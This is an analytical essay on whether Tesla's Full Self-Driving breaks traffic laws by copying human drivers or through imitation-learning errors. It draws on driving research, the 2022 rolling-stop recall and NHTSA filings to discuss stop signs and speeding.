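The main difficulty in measuring how often drivers run red lights is choosing what to divide by. Most drivers who cross a junction have a green light, and many who meet a red are stuck behind another car. Only a driver who meets a red with a clear path to the line can run it, so a rate per passing car makes the habit look rarer than a rate per opportunity. The count should also separate drivers who enter just after the yellow ends from those who drive through a light that has been red for some time. Entering just after the yellow is a common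 risk that people take, while driving through a long-red light is much rarer and usually means that the driver didn't see it. A network that copied both groups faithfully would learn mainly to enter just after the yellow ends.

Rolling stops and modest speeding would rank near the top of any plausible list of violations by frequency. Entering late on a yellow would rank well below them, at least per opportunity, and driving through a light that has been red for some time or down the wrong side of the road would be near the bottom. This order is rough, and not every item has reliable numbers, but the gaps between the top and the bottom are probably large enough for a useful test.

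### Where copied violations should turn up

If FSD breaks the law because it copies people, it should often commit the violations that are common among human drivers and rarely commit the others. For example, it should often roll through stop signs but almost never enter an opposing lane. A car that stopped perfectly at every sign but regularly turned into oncoming traffic wouldn't fit this prediction, since few recorded drivers do that.

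The prediction depends somewhat on how the software selects actions. A policy that samples should break each rule about as often as people do in the same situation. A policy that takes the most likely action should almost always do what most drivers do, so a violation that 30 percent of drivers commit at some junction could disappear completely, while one that 70 percent commit would become standard. A violation that hardly anyone commits should stay rare under both designs.

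Violations copied from human drivers should also resemble human ones in their details. The car would roll through stop signs at about the speed people do, and more often at junctions with a clear view and no traffic. It would speed with the flow of traffic, and more on wide, straight roads. It would run red lights by entering the junction just after the light turned red, not by stopping at a red light and then setting off before it changed.

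Testing the prediction requires violation rates, but public evidence about FSD consists largely of individual incidents. Tesla reports that cars using FSD drove more than 700 million non-highway miles in North America in 2025. If they met one red light every two miles, they would have met 350 million. Even if they ran only one in a million, there would be 350 violations, enough for many videos and complaints. People are also more likely to report a car that runs a red light than one that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, because only the red light frightens them. Complaints can therefore make a rare violation look more common than a frequent one.

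A match between FSD's violations and human ones wouldn't prove that FSD learned them by imitation. Tesla's speed settings also produce speeding that looks human, since people choose them to drive as they normally would. A maker could also write a rule that tells the car to roll slowly through stop signs, and the result would look much like a copied habit. A mismatch is more informative, because if FSD often commits a violation that drivers almost never commit, faithful copying can't be the main reason.

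### What selection and later training would have to achieve

Tesla's main reply is that it selects its training clips, so they aren't a random sample of human driving. The formula still holds, but the policy copies the mix of actions in the selected clips. How strong this reply is depends on how much selection can change that mix.

After grading, the odds of lawful to unlawful clips equal the odds before grading multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates. In the stop-sign example, the odds start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Graders who pass 90 percent of the full stops and 80 percent of the rolls multiply the odds by 1.125. To make a full stop the most likely action, the graders would have to be more than 199 times as likely to pass a full stop as a roll. For a policy that samples its actions to stop fully 99 percent of the time, the ratio of pass rates would have to be about 19,700. If Tesla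 started with a million such clips and kept every full stop, the graders could pass only about 50 of the 995,000 rolls.

Filtering out violations is much easier for less common habits. If 30 percent of drivers break a rule and graders are twice as likely to pass lawful clips, the share of violations falls to about 18 percent. To get it down to 1 percent, graders would have to be about 42 times as likely to pass lawful clips. If only 1 percent of drivers break the rule, the unfiltered data already meets that standard. The more common a habit is, the more accurate the selection has to be, and common habits are also the ones human graders are most likely to share and overlook.

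Graders who were told only to look for good driving would be unlikely to reach a ratio of 199, but software could if Tesla programmed it to look for the violation. The car records its own speed, so a few lines of code could find the clips in which it reached zero before the line. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz anticipate this in their slides, where they write that Tesla's "glue code" has "shifted to offline". By glue code they apparently mean the hand-written rules that used to link the parts of a driving system. On this reading, Tesla would move the stop-sign rule from the car to the software that chooses the training data.

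Applying a rule to the training data would weaken the claim that lawful driving emerges simply from good examples, because someone at Tesla would have decided which law to enforce and written a test for it. The method can still produce a car that stops smoothly and at a natural point, which is hard to program directly.

Losing 99.5 percent of the clips probably isn't a serious obstacle for a company with Tesla's fleet. Elluswamy says the fleet could produce 500 years of driving each day. If that driving included just one stop sign an hour, it would yield about 4.4 million stop-sign clips a day. Half a percent of them, or about 22,000, would show full stops, so Tesla could collect a million in about a month and a half.

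Research on smaller datasets also suggests that a planner can learn from a small, well-chosen subset of the data. Sonmez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bronstein and others in which a planner trained on a selected 10 percent of a dataset performed as well as one trained on all of it and had far fewer collisions. But Bronstein's team selected scenes by their predicted difficulty, and 10 percent is twenty times the share of data that would remain in the stop-sign example.

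Sonmez and colleagues also show how loosely this field can use the word "expert." They train a planner partly on the paths of vehicles that happened to be near the recording car, and treat those paths as extra expert demonstrations. Their method removes vehicles that leave the sensors' view, stray more than 50 meters from the recording car or sit outside the drivable area. It then favors vehicles that turn and change lanes a lot, because these are more informative. None of the filters checks whether the driver obeyed the law. The choice makes sense for their purpose, since the planner improved overall and had fewer collisions, but it could also bring in more of the abrupt lane changes that a traffic officer would object to. The planner doesn't rely on the demonstrations alone, because it scores candidate paths on several measures, including adherence to traffic rules, before choosing one.

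Training after the copying stage can also change the policy. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2019 paper in which Waymo researchers altered recorded human driving so that a simulated vehicle crashed or ran off the road, then trained a model to avoid these outcomes. In a 2022 paper, Waymo researchers added penalties to imitation learning. The argument about common and incorrect behavior applies fully only to a network trained by copying alone. Tesla's more recent releases also use rewards and penalties. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves point out that language models are trained in a second stage because a reward can separate correct from incorrect answers.

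In a standard version of this second stage, training rewards good actions but also penalizes the policy for moving away from what it first learned by copying. The best policy then multiplies the copied probability of each action by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reward for the action, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its old behavior. To turn a policy that stops fully once in 200 times into one that does so 99 times in 100, the reward for stopping has to exceed the reward for rolling by about 9.9 times β. For the habit that 30 percent of drivers share, a difference of about 3.7 times β is enough to reduce it to the same 1 time in 100. Tesla hasn't said whether it uses this version.

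The effect of a penalty grows exponentially with its size, so a fairly modest one can overcome even a nearly universal habit, whereas grading needs a pass-rate ratio in the thousands. Detecting the violation is harder than setting the size of the penalty. The software has to recognize illegal turns and merges that force another driver to brake, in many different places. Identifying an unsafe merge takes judgment because there is no clear test like a stop line, and a penalty for small gaps alone might teach the car to wait on the ramp until traffic clears.

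Bagnell's account of Aurora suggests another way to change the mixture. Aurora learns from expert drivers, and people can also label simulated situations by choosing which of two maneuvers they prefer, which helps with events too rare for the experts to have met. A company that records its own drivers can tell them to stop fully at every sign. Tesla's customers produced most of its recordings without such instructions, so Tesla has to find lawful behavior in their everyday driving.

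If Tesla does all this well, how often its cars commit each violation should no longer match how often human drivers do. Rolling stops are common and easy to detect, so a company could choose to remove them before most other bad habits. The remaining violations would be ones Tesla hadn't looked for, had chosen to tolerate, or couldn't fix by changing the training examples because they didn't come from those examples.

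## The case that violations are mistakes, not copied habits

Careful drivers rarely enter an opposing lane or pull away from a stop line while the light is red, so if FSD does either noticeably more often, it has probably failed to copy them.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers leave the stop line on red once in 100,000 stops at a certain kind of junction, and a car running Full Self-Driving does it once in 1,000. A system that copied the drivers perfectly would do it only as often as they do, so copying can explain at most one in 100 of the car's violations.

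Researchers have found several ways a network trained on lawful driving can end up breaking the law, though mostly in simulators and in models from universities and companies other than Tesla. Outsiders can't examine FSD's network to see which of them apply to it.

### Misreading the scene

Suppose a car is waiting at a red left-turn arrow when the nearby signal for the through lanes turns green. If the network links that green light to its own lane, the car will go on red. The car is copying drivers who went on green in the recordings, but it is following the wrong signal. A parked truck may also hide a sign that forbids a left turn, or worn paint may make a two-way street look like a wide one-way street. In each case, the maneuver would be legal if the road were as the network represents it.

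An end-to-end network doesn't have to output the color of the light separately, so engineers may have to train it to do so. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) added training signals for the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line, and gave extra weight to rare moments of braking and setting off. On recorded real-world driving, the planned path overshot the stop line on red in 6.8 percent of cases, down from 7.3 percent. The model also stopped more often at green lights. Such a small gain suggests either that misreading the light didn't cause most of the overshoots or that the extra training did little to reduce misreading.

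Networks can also make mistakes because some objects usually appear together. Traffic lights and crosswalks are often at the same junction, and *CausalVAD* (2026) argues that a model classifies road elements less accurately because it uses one to recognize the other.

Misreading the light can't explain every red-light violation, however. In one experiment in *DriveZero* (2026), the policy received the state of each light as an input instead of having to recognize it in an image. It still had a red-light violation rate of 3.88 percent, counting only scenes where the recorded human driver obeyed the signal. Adding a reward for obeying lights lowered the rate to 2.03 percent. Even before this change, the policy apparently learned from rewards, so its violations probably weren't copied from human drivers either.

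### Small errors that grow

A car turning left might enter the junction a few degrees off the angle a human driver would take. Halfway through the turn, it is then too far left and facing the wrong side of the street it is about to enter. No careful driver was ever in that position, so the recordings contain no example of how to get out of it. The lane ahead looks like any other, and the car may follow it against the traffic.

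Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. (Drew Bagnell is the same researcher who now works on Aurora's trucks.) Let ε be the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reached. Let T be the number of steps in the drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, with 1 for the worst driving. If J is the total expected cost, then:

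J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

T is squared because it enters the calculation twice. The chance of an error at some point in the drive is roughly εT. That error may put the car somewhere unfamiliar, where it can drive badly for all the remaining steps, of which there may be almost T.

For example, a policy that makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds takes 300 steps. If it departs from the expert once in 100,000 decisions, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of doing so during the drive. If it recovers at once, the expected number of bad steps is 0.003. If every step after an error is also bad, and errors are equally likely at any moment, an error leads to about 150 bad steps on average, and the expected number rises to 0.45. The bound is 0.9, which is the expected number if all the errors come at the first step. Doubling the drive to a minute doubles the expected number with immediate recovery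 to 0.006 but quadruples the bound to 3.6.

A drive of T steps can contain at most T bad ones, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

This is a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some problems reach the bound, but also gives conditions under which the cost grows only in proportion to T. The policy must rarely make mistakes in the situations its own driving leads to, and a good driver who took over after a mistake must be able to recover quickly. If a mistake never adds more than 20 steps' worth of cost, the expected cost in the 30-second example is at most 0.06.

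Recovery is usually easy on a straight road, where the lane markings show which way to steer. Junctions are harder, as Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle*, a test of six end-to-end driving models on ordinary turns. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that judges short plans made from moments in recorded human drives, and they planned 86 to 95 percent of the benchmark's turns successfully. But when all six had to drive through turns themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed an average of 36 percent. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent, depending on the simulator.

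In nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, and the most common failure was leaving the road or hitting something beside it. To find the cause, Gao's team rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Depending on the model, the car then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had passed before, but only when it was rotated toward one side. Moving the car 5 centimeters sideways made almost no difference. In turns that had failed, the team also rotated each new plan just enough to cancel the car's heading error. About half of those turns then succeeded, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed very few.

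These failures of driving skill don't directly measure violations, because the benchmark counts a turn as passed even if the car crosses a lane marking or runs a red light. A car that turns too wide could easily cross a center line and still pass. Gao and colleagues also report that most of the models ran between 32 and 59 percent of the red lights in one simulator, though with only one run per model.

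Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, called DAgger, is to let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and have an expert show what to do in them. The policy then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. DAgger still works on current models. Gao's team started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19 percent of turns in one simulator. Further training on human driving raised this to 51 percent, and a stage that used situations the model itself had got into raised it to 76 percent. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, used a version of the method to raise the SimLingo model's score on long simulated routes from 22 to 44.

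In Tesla's simulator, the driving network's actions affect what happens next, which should help for the same reason. FSD is therefore probably less prone to compounding error than a model trained only on recordings. Tesla hasn't published a comparable test of FSD's turns, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

### Following the wrong cue

A network can detect everything correctly and still respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to brake from the same recordings. Only one network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, without learning to respond to pedestrians. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

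They point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game as evidence that this happens in practice. The experiment compared two networks, only one of which received a record of the car's recent motion. That network was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings it hadn't seen. When it drove, though, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other network. A driver who has been braking usually keeps braking, so a network can use past motion to predict braking in a recording without learning when a car should brake.

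At a traffic light, the misleading cue might be the car in the next lane. Suppose Tesla has 1,000 clips of a driver waiting at the line beside another car. In 950 of them, the two lanes share a signal, and both cars move off when it turns green. A network that ignored the signal and copied the neighboring car would match the driver in those 950 clips. It would be wrong only in the other 50, where the neighboring car has a green light and the driver has a red arrow. Training penalizes the network for those 50, but a moving car fills far more of the image than a signal does, so the neighboring car may be the easier cue to learn. The Tesla would then behave correctly at most lights but run a red arrow when the car beside it moved off on green.

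More examples of the exceptions should weaken the false cue. Sonmez and colleagues illustrate their method with one such exception, in which the expert waits at a red light while the vehicles around it move.

Recent models still have the problem. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a planner that receives the exact position of every vehicle, obstacle and traffic light from the simulator, so it can't misread the scene. The planner had learned a maneuver that cones triggered, wherever they stood. When the researchers moved a construction site from the car's lane into the opposite lane, the planner still chose a path as if the site were blocking its own lane. When they left the construction sign in place but removed the cones behind it, the planner didn't react.

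Their most relevant case involves overtaking on a two-way road. The planner used the car's own rotation as a sign that the road was clear, and it completed the maneuver despite oncoming traffic. All the examples it learned from showed the maneuver done correctly. Presumably, cars in the training data pulled out only when they had room to pass, so the car's angle predicted a clear road as well as checking for oncoming traffic did.

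Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, found signs of the same thing in a camera-based model. Its planner focused closely on distant and often hidden parts of the scene, and the researchers suspect that it had memorized landmarks. When they gave the planner a coarser picture with less to memorize, the share of test routes it completed rose from 36 to 57 percent. Its average distance from the recorded paths hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the improvement. The final model still ran red lights in 19 percent of its unsuccessful runs. In one of them, the car ran the light once pedestrians had finished crossing, which the researchers say suggests causal confusion. The model may have treated the clear crosswalk as permission to go because crosswalks often clear shortly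 before the light turns green.

A false cue may also affect the car's driving only occasionally. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed road users one at a time from the input of a planner called SparseDrive and measured how far its planned path moved. Road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that couldn't. But in individual frames, an irrelevant road user sometimes moved the path as much as a real hazard did. That pattern would fit a car that handles a junction properly for weeks and then does something inexplicable there.

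### When the route and the road disagree

FSD also has to follow a route to the driver's destination. If the map is out of date, the route may include a left turn into a street that has become one-way, even though the cameras show a no-entry sign. Or the route may require a right turn when the car is in a lane marked for going straight. A person who notices the conflict normally ignores the directions and takes the next turn. A network has to learn to do this, and its training examples may not teach it. If a developer produces the route for each clip by tracing where the driver went, the route and the driving always agree, so the examples never include a route the car should ignore.

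Gao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to improve their policy by pushing the car off course at junctions and training it to return. Afterwards, the policy relied more on the route it was given. When they displaced the route by 1.75 meters, the planned path moved by 38 percent of that distance, or about 67 centimeters, roughly twice as far as in a comparison model. A car 1.9 meters wide in the middle of a 3.7-meter lane has about 90 centimeters to spare on each side. If the effect stayed proportional, a route 3 meters off would push the car over the lane line.

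One of their simulators supplies routes that are several meters off at corners. The researchers tested the policy on 12 turns there that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. After that training, it drove only 2 of them cleanly with the supplied route, but 11 with an accurate one. Training it with deliberately inaccurate routes made it rely less on the route, and it then drove 6 cleanly with the supplied one.

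This shows that a bad route can spoil a turn, though this policy had learned to depend on the route unusually strongly. Gao's team tested whether inaccurate routes explained the failures of the six original models and ruled that out. How often a wrong map or route leads FSD into a violation is an open question, but it should be one of the easier ones for Tesla to answer, because its engineers can compare the route with the road after each incident.

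### Failures of imitation without a bad habit

Compounding error and causal confusion are failures of imitation learning, and a car with hand-written rules wouldn't have them in this form. But both can happen even if every driver in the training data obeys the law. Imitation learning can therefore cause a violation that the car didn't copy from human drivers.

The simulator experiments help distinguish mistakes from copied habits because many of the models didn't learn from people. The planners that Gerstenecker and Holtz studied learned by copying PDM-Lite, a program that follows written rules and scores almost perfectly on a standard driving test. PDM-Lite has no habit of rushing to beat the light, but the planners still ran red lights and drove toward oncoming traffic. *LEAD* (2025), which also uses a rule-based expert, attributes most of the gap between its model and that expert to weaknesses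 of behavior cloning, such as compounding error.

This is a problem for Tesla's policy of copying only good driving, because excellent drivers rarely drift out of position and their best driving contains few examples of getting back. Zhong and colleagues found that near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame some of their planner's failures on an expert that changed lanes in almost the same way every time. Strict grading can therefore remove copied violations but make mistaken ones more likely, unless simulation or other training supplies the missing examples.

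A network can also learn a maneuver from good driving and then use it in the wrong place by mistake. Sensible drivers cross to the oncoming side to get around a parked truck, or a puddle like the one in Elluswamy's example. From them, a network learns that the opposing lane is sometimes available. If it then mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it commits a wrong-lane violation even though the habit it learned was lawful.

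A bad habit can also combine with an error. Drivers who speed up at a yellow light leave themselves very little time, so a car that copies them needs equally precise timing. A slight delay would make it run the red light, while the same delay would be harmless in a car that normally stops for yellow.

A driving system can break traffic laws without imitating human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy that learned by driving among simulated vehicles for rewards, with no human examples. It ran stop signs, probably because its training did not reward stopping at them. In 62 percent of the violations, there was no other vehicle it needed to deal with. An observer could easily have mistaken this for a human habit.

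The weakness of the mistake explanation is that it can fit almost any violation that people rarely commit. Someone can always suggest a hidden sign or a false cue, and nobody can check without access to the network. To be useful, the explanation has to predict something that copying doesn't. If violations are mistakes, they should cluster at places that are hard to interpret, such as junctions with several signals side by side, and recur there under the same software. They should also be about as common in heavy traffic as on empty streets, whereas people break traffic laws mostly when nobody is coming.

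Tesla could test this more directly with the counting rule from the *DriveZero* experiment. For each FSD violation, it could check what customers did when they drove through the same junction themselves under the same signal. If nearly all of them obeyed the law, the car didn't learn the violation from them, although it may have learned it elsewhere. If most of them also broke the law, copying is the better explanation.

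## Stop signs: can a common human habit be trained out

Tesla has in effect made this comparison for stop signs. It measured how people behave at them, found that hardly anyone stops fully, and specially trained the network to do so. But FSD was already rolling through stop signs almost three years before Musk demonstrated version 12, and the cause then was a rule that Tesla's programmers had written.

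### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

On 20 October 2020, Tesla released software to the customers in its early, limited test of FSD Beta. It included a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction where every approach has a stop sign) without stopping. Tesla explained the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form on which a carmaker notifies the agency of a defect.

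The car rolled through an all-way stop only if the driver had enabled the function in the settings. The car also had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph, with a sufficient view of the junction and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph threshold is almost exactly 2.5 meters per second, which was probably the figure in the code.

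Tesla offered rolling stops as an option, although they break the law in most states, as Green Car Reports notes. CarExpert points out that Tesla had openly promoted the behavior as part of a driving mode called "Assertive," which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. The car rolled through stop signs in much the same circumstances as a considerate human driver does, slowly, on a quiet street, when nobody is coming. An onlooker could easily have mistaken this for a habit the car had picked up from people.

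NHTSA met Tesla to discuss the function on 10 January 2022 and again on 19 January. The next day, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. An over-the-air update switched the function off in early February, so owners didn't need to visit a garage. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively", but it made that decision after two meetings with the regulator.

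Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The function allowed up to 5.6 mph, nearly three times that speed, but a car going that fast can still stop within about two feet once it brakes hard. The greater risk, which a lower speed doesn't remove, is that the car fails to detect a cyclist and never brakes.

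Tesla also told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports related to the function. This is some evidence in Musk's favor, but Tesla's report doesn't include how many owners had enabled the function or how many stop signs their cars had rolled through, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

### Incomplete stops after the recall

Removing the function didn't make FSD stop reliably. In September 2022, *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign* (Nedelea, 2022) reported that a driver who got a ticket blamed the software. The Autopian describes another incident, in which a Tesla supporter named Gerber was using FSD Beta when the car approached a stop sign at around 35 mph and failed to stop. Some Tesla fans replied that he had taken over too soon, since the line was a little beyond the sign. Either way, people don't habitually roll through stop signs at anything like that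 speed, so a missed sign or late braking is a much better explanation than a copied habit.

NHTSA raised the subject again on 25 January 2023, when it told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four kinds of road situation and asked for a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covered 362,758 cars. NHTSA (2023) listed "entering a stop sign-controlled intersection without coming to a complete stop" among the unsafe behaviors. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that this concern applied particularly to intersections clear of other road users, and that Tesla disagreed with the agency but went ahead with the recall.

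These cars still relied mostly on hand-written rules to choose their actions, and Tesla had already disabled the rule that permitted rolling. FSD could therefore make incomplete stops at empty junctions for reasons other than copying people. The cause may have been something as simple as code that released the brakes slightly early. When version 12 rolled through a stop sign later that year, imitation was a plausible cause but not the only possible one.

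### What Tesla disclosed during the livestream

During the August 2023 livestream, the car rolled over a stop line. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* quotes Musk as saying in the stream that version 12 was "just doing what people do".

Accounts of the drive contain two figures for how many people stop completely. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said that barely 5 percent of drivers do, since most creep forward at a few miles per hour while looking around, and his companion corrected the figure to 0.5 percent. Kothari reports only the corrected number and attributes it to Elluswamy, who was sitting beside Musk.

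The two reports also differ on what the 0.5 percent measures. Kothari describes it as the share of people who actually stop at stop signs, while Notebookcheck describes it as the share who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, which would be a much weaker finding. If every driver had an independent 59 percent chance of stopping fully at each sign, only about 0.5 percent would stop fully at ten signs in a row, even though most individual stops would be legal. A network trained on these drivers would learn to stop if it always took the most common action.

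Tesla hasn't published the analysis, so the question remains open. But Kothari reports that Musk also said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Tesla would have had little need to do this if the ordinary training clips had shown mostly full stops, so his remark fits better with the stronger reading, in which nearly every recorded stop was incomplete.

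This is the best public evidence that FSD copied a violation from human drivers. Tesla's engineers had measured the habit, the network was learning from people who had it, and Tesla found that it had to train the network differently to get a legal stop. The car then behaved as you would expect if the network had copied the habit. The evidence would be much stronger if Tesla had shown how often the network stopped before and after the special training. Musk also didn't make clear whether the build he was driving had already been through that training. If it had, the training wasn't yet fully effective. The build was an early one, from about three months before Tesla released version 12 to its employees.

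A post about the drive, *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, "Nothing But Nets"*, observes that the network had learned a "California creep", the same behavior that had led to an earlier recall, but this time Tesla had no function to disable.

According to Musk, Tesla had to train the car separately to respect stop signs. This also weakens Tesla's later claim to European regulators that lawful driving emerges from good examples.

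### How Tesla could have trained the car to stop

Tesla hasn't said what the special training involved. Several methods would fit Musk's remarks, and what follows is inferred from how such networks learn.

Tesla may have selected clips in which the driver stopped. Musk said during the drive that the data needs curation, and according to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), the curation software combines AI with ordinary lines of code. That software could easily have included a test for full stops, though checking that the car stopped before the line is harder than checking its speed. Drivers who stop often do so beyond the line, where they can see past a parked van or a hedge. If the software checked only speed, the network would learn to make full stops in the wrong place. Alternatively, Tesla could have kept the other clips and given the rare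 full stops extra weight.

The word "artificially" could also mean that Tesla created the examples. It could have paid people to drive around and stop properly at every sign, or altered the speeds in a recording of a rolling stop so that the car appeared to reach zero at the line. The altered speeds would no longer match the video, which would show the car moving into the junction when the speed record had it standing still. Tesla would have to cut the clip at the line or generate new video of a stationary car. The post about the "California creep" mentions synthetic imagery as part of version 12's training, but doesn't say where the information came from or whether any of the imagery showed stop signs.

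A rule written into the car's software would probably be the most dependable way to make it stop fully. If Musk was right that no line of code told version 12 to stop at stop signs, Tesla wasn't using such a rule in August 2023. Tesla may have added one since, or it may have added a penalty in training for rolling through, because later versions of FSD also learn from rewards.

An outsider might be able to tell some of these methods apart by watching the car. A car following a written rule would tend to stop at nearly the same distance from the line every time, while one using a network trained on selected clips would vary more, as people do. None of the methods would help if the car failed to detect the sign.

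### How FSD behaves at stop signs now

No independent test or systematic log of FSD's stops in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The available evidence is weak, but it suggests that the car now usually stops.

In an undated post in a forum thread called *Electric Vehicles*, one owner complains that FSD "stops on the line no matter what", then creeps forward very slowly and waits for too large a gap, at least before left turns across traffic. The owner, who claims not to be an aggressive driver, finds it more cautious at stop signs than any human. If this is typical, Tesla has overcorrected the human habit of rolling through stop signs. But this is one person's impression, and the owner may have mistaken a very slow roll for a stop.

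NHTSA's current investigation points in the same direction. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), a letter from the agency to Tesla, describes the traffic violations that drivers and others had reported. They involve red lights, opposing lanes and the wrong use of lanes at junctions, but not rolling stops. The letter does cover FSD's response to traffic signs in general, and for each crash it asks Tesla to record when the car came to a complete stop. The absence of rolling stops from the reported violations is only mildly encouraging, since people rarely report them.

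Tesla's European tests add little, because the summary's pass rate for intersections doesn't separate out stop signs.

Owners could now collect better evidence themselves. Tesla's 2025 holiday update added the car's speed and self-driving state to its dashcam recordings, according to Teslarati. A group of owners could save every approach to a stop sign with FSD on, whether or not the car stopped, and check whether the speed reached zero before the line. If 300 approaches contained no rolling stop, the true rate would very probably be below 1 percent. Recordings of the same owners driving manually would provide a human rate for comparison and settle what Elluswamy's 0.5 percent means. Tesla could quickly run the same checks across its fleet.

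### What a full stop costs

The usual complaint about full stops is that they annoy the driver behind, who expects the car ahead to keep moving and may honk or rear-end it. In a comment on Brad Templeton's 2022 blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, one reader says he almost always stops completely, except when he suspects the person behind him doesn't know what "stop" means.

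The stop itself adds little time. A car that brakes and accelerates gently, at 2 meters per second squared, loses about a second and a quarter compared with rolling through at 5.6 mph, or about half a second compared with rolling through at 2 mph, plus however long it stands still. Most of the delay that the owner in the forum describes must come from what the car does after it stops. Where a hedge or a parked car blocks the view from the line, a law-abiding car has to stop at the line and then edge forward until it can see. People tend to merge the two steps into one slow roll. Tesla can make the second step quicker while keeping the full stop, so some of the delay that owners blame on the law may be due to tuning.

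The risk of being hit from behind is harder to judge. A following driver could look left for cross traffic, assume the car ahead has gone, and hit it. Tesla could count how often this happens at stop signs with FSD on and off, but it hasn't published that comparison.

NHTSA (2022) justified requiring the stop by saying that failing to stop increases the risk of a crash, and Tesla accepted in its recall report that entering an all-way stop without halting "may increase the risk of collision". Neither quantified the risk. According to Insurance Journal, NHTSA also relied on federal law, which forbids manufacturers to sell vehicles with safety defects. The prohibition applied even though the function was working exactly as Tesla had designed it.

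The rule still has sensible reasons behind it. At an all-way stop, drivers take turns according to who arrived first, and a car that never fully stops makes that order harder to judge. Pedestrians also look for a stopped car before stepping off the curb. With a Level 2 system, the pause gives the supervising human a moment to notice something the cameras have missed.

Templeton thought the recall was a mistake, and his title calls it "a very bad new power for NHTSA". Replying to the reader who always stops, he argues that many countries hardly use stop signs. They build roundabouts or put up yield signs, which let a driver roll through if nobody else has priority, and he says their safety records are better than America's. Tesla's function treated a stop sign roughly as a yield sign when the view was clear and the street was slow. But countries differ in many ways besides their signs, and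 everyone at a junction with a yield sign knows that cars might not stop. Templeton makes a good argument for replacing many American stop signs, but a less persuasive one for letting one company's cars ignore those that remain.

Isaacson wrote in 2023 that a federal study was under way on whether self-driving cars could imitate human habits that blur the traffic rules, such as creeping past stop signs. Teslarati repeats the claim and attributes the study to the "National Highway Safety Board", but no US agency has that name. Isaacson may have meant NHTSA or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate cars. The claim remains unconfirmed and may refer only to NHTSA's discussions with Tesla.

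If NHTSA did study the idea, it has shown no sign of adopting it. It asked for the second recall only months before Isaacson's book came out, and in its December 2025 letter it still treats potentially illegal responses to traffic signs as a possible defect.

Tesla kept its programmed rolling stop for fifteen months, until NHTSA objected. By Musk's account, NHTSA's objection was also why Tesla trained version 12 to stop fully. Tesla's engineers needed outside pressure both times because they regarded the rolling stop as normal driving. Once they had to remove it, they had an unusually easy target, since a full stop is simple to define and measure.

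## Speeding and aggressive merging: copied habit or design choice

Tesla gave up the rolling stop when NHTSA objected, but it openly defends driving above the speed limit. Many people think a car should keep up with traffic even when the traffic is speeding, though hardly anyone thinks it should run a red light because the cars around it do. A Tesla doing 72 mph in a 65 mph zone is committing a violation that the company ought to remove if the standard is the posted limit. If the standard is what surrounding drivers do, the car is driving well and would get in the way at 65.

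Tesla offers settings that allow FSD to speed, so at least some of its speeding is a design choice. But speeding is also one of the most common violations among human drivers, and a network trained on ordinary drivers would probably have learned it without those settings.

### From offsets to Mad Max

FSD detects the speed limit with its cameras and map data. In earlier versions, the driver controlled speed mainly by setting an offset, a margin added to that limit. According to the *Speed Assist* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, a driver using cruise control can touch the speed limit sign on the screen to set the car's speed to the detected limit plus any offset. With FSD on, the limit plus the offset is only the maximum speed.

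American drivers can now also choose a profile, which describes a driving style instead of giving a number. The profiles include Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

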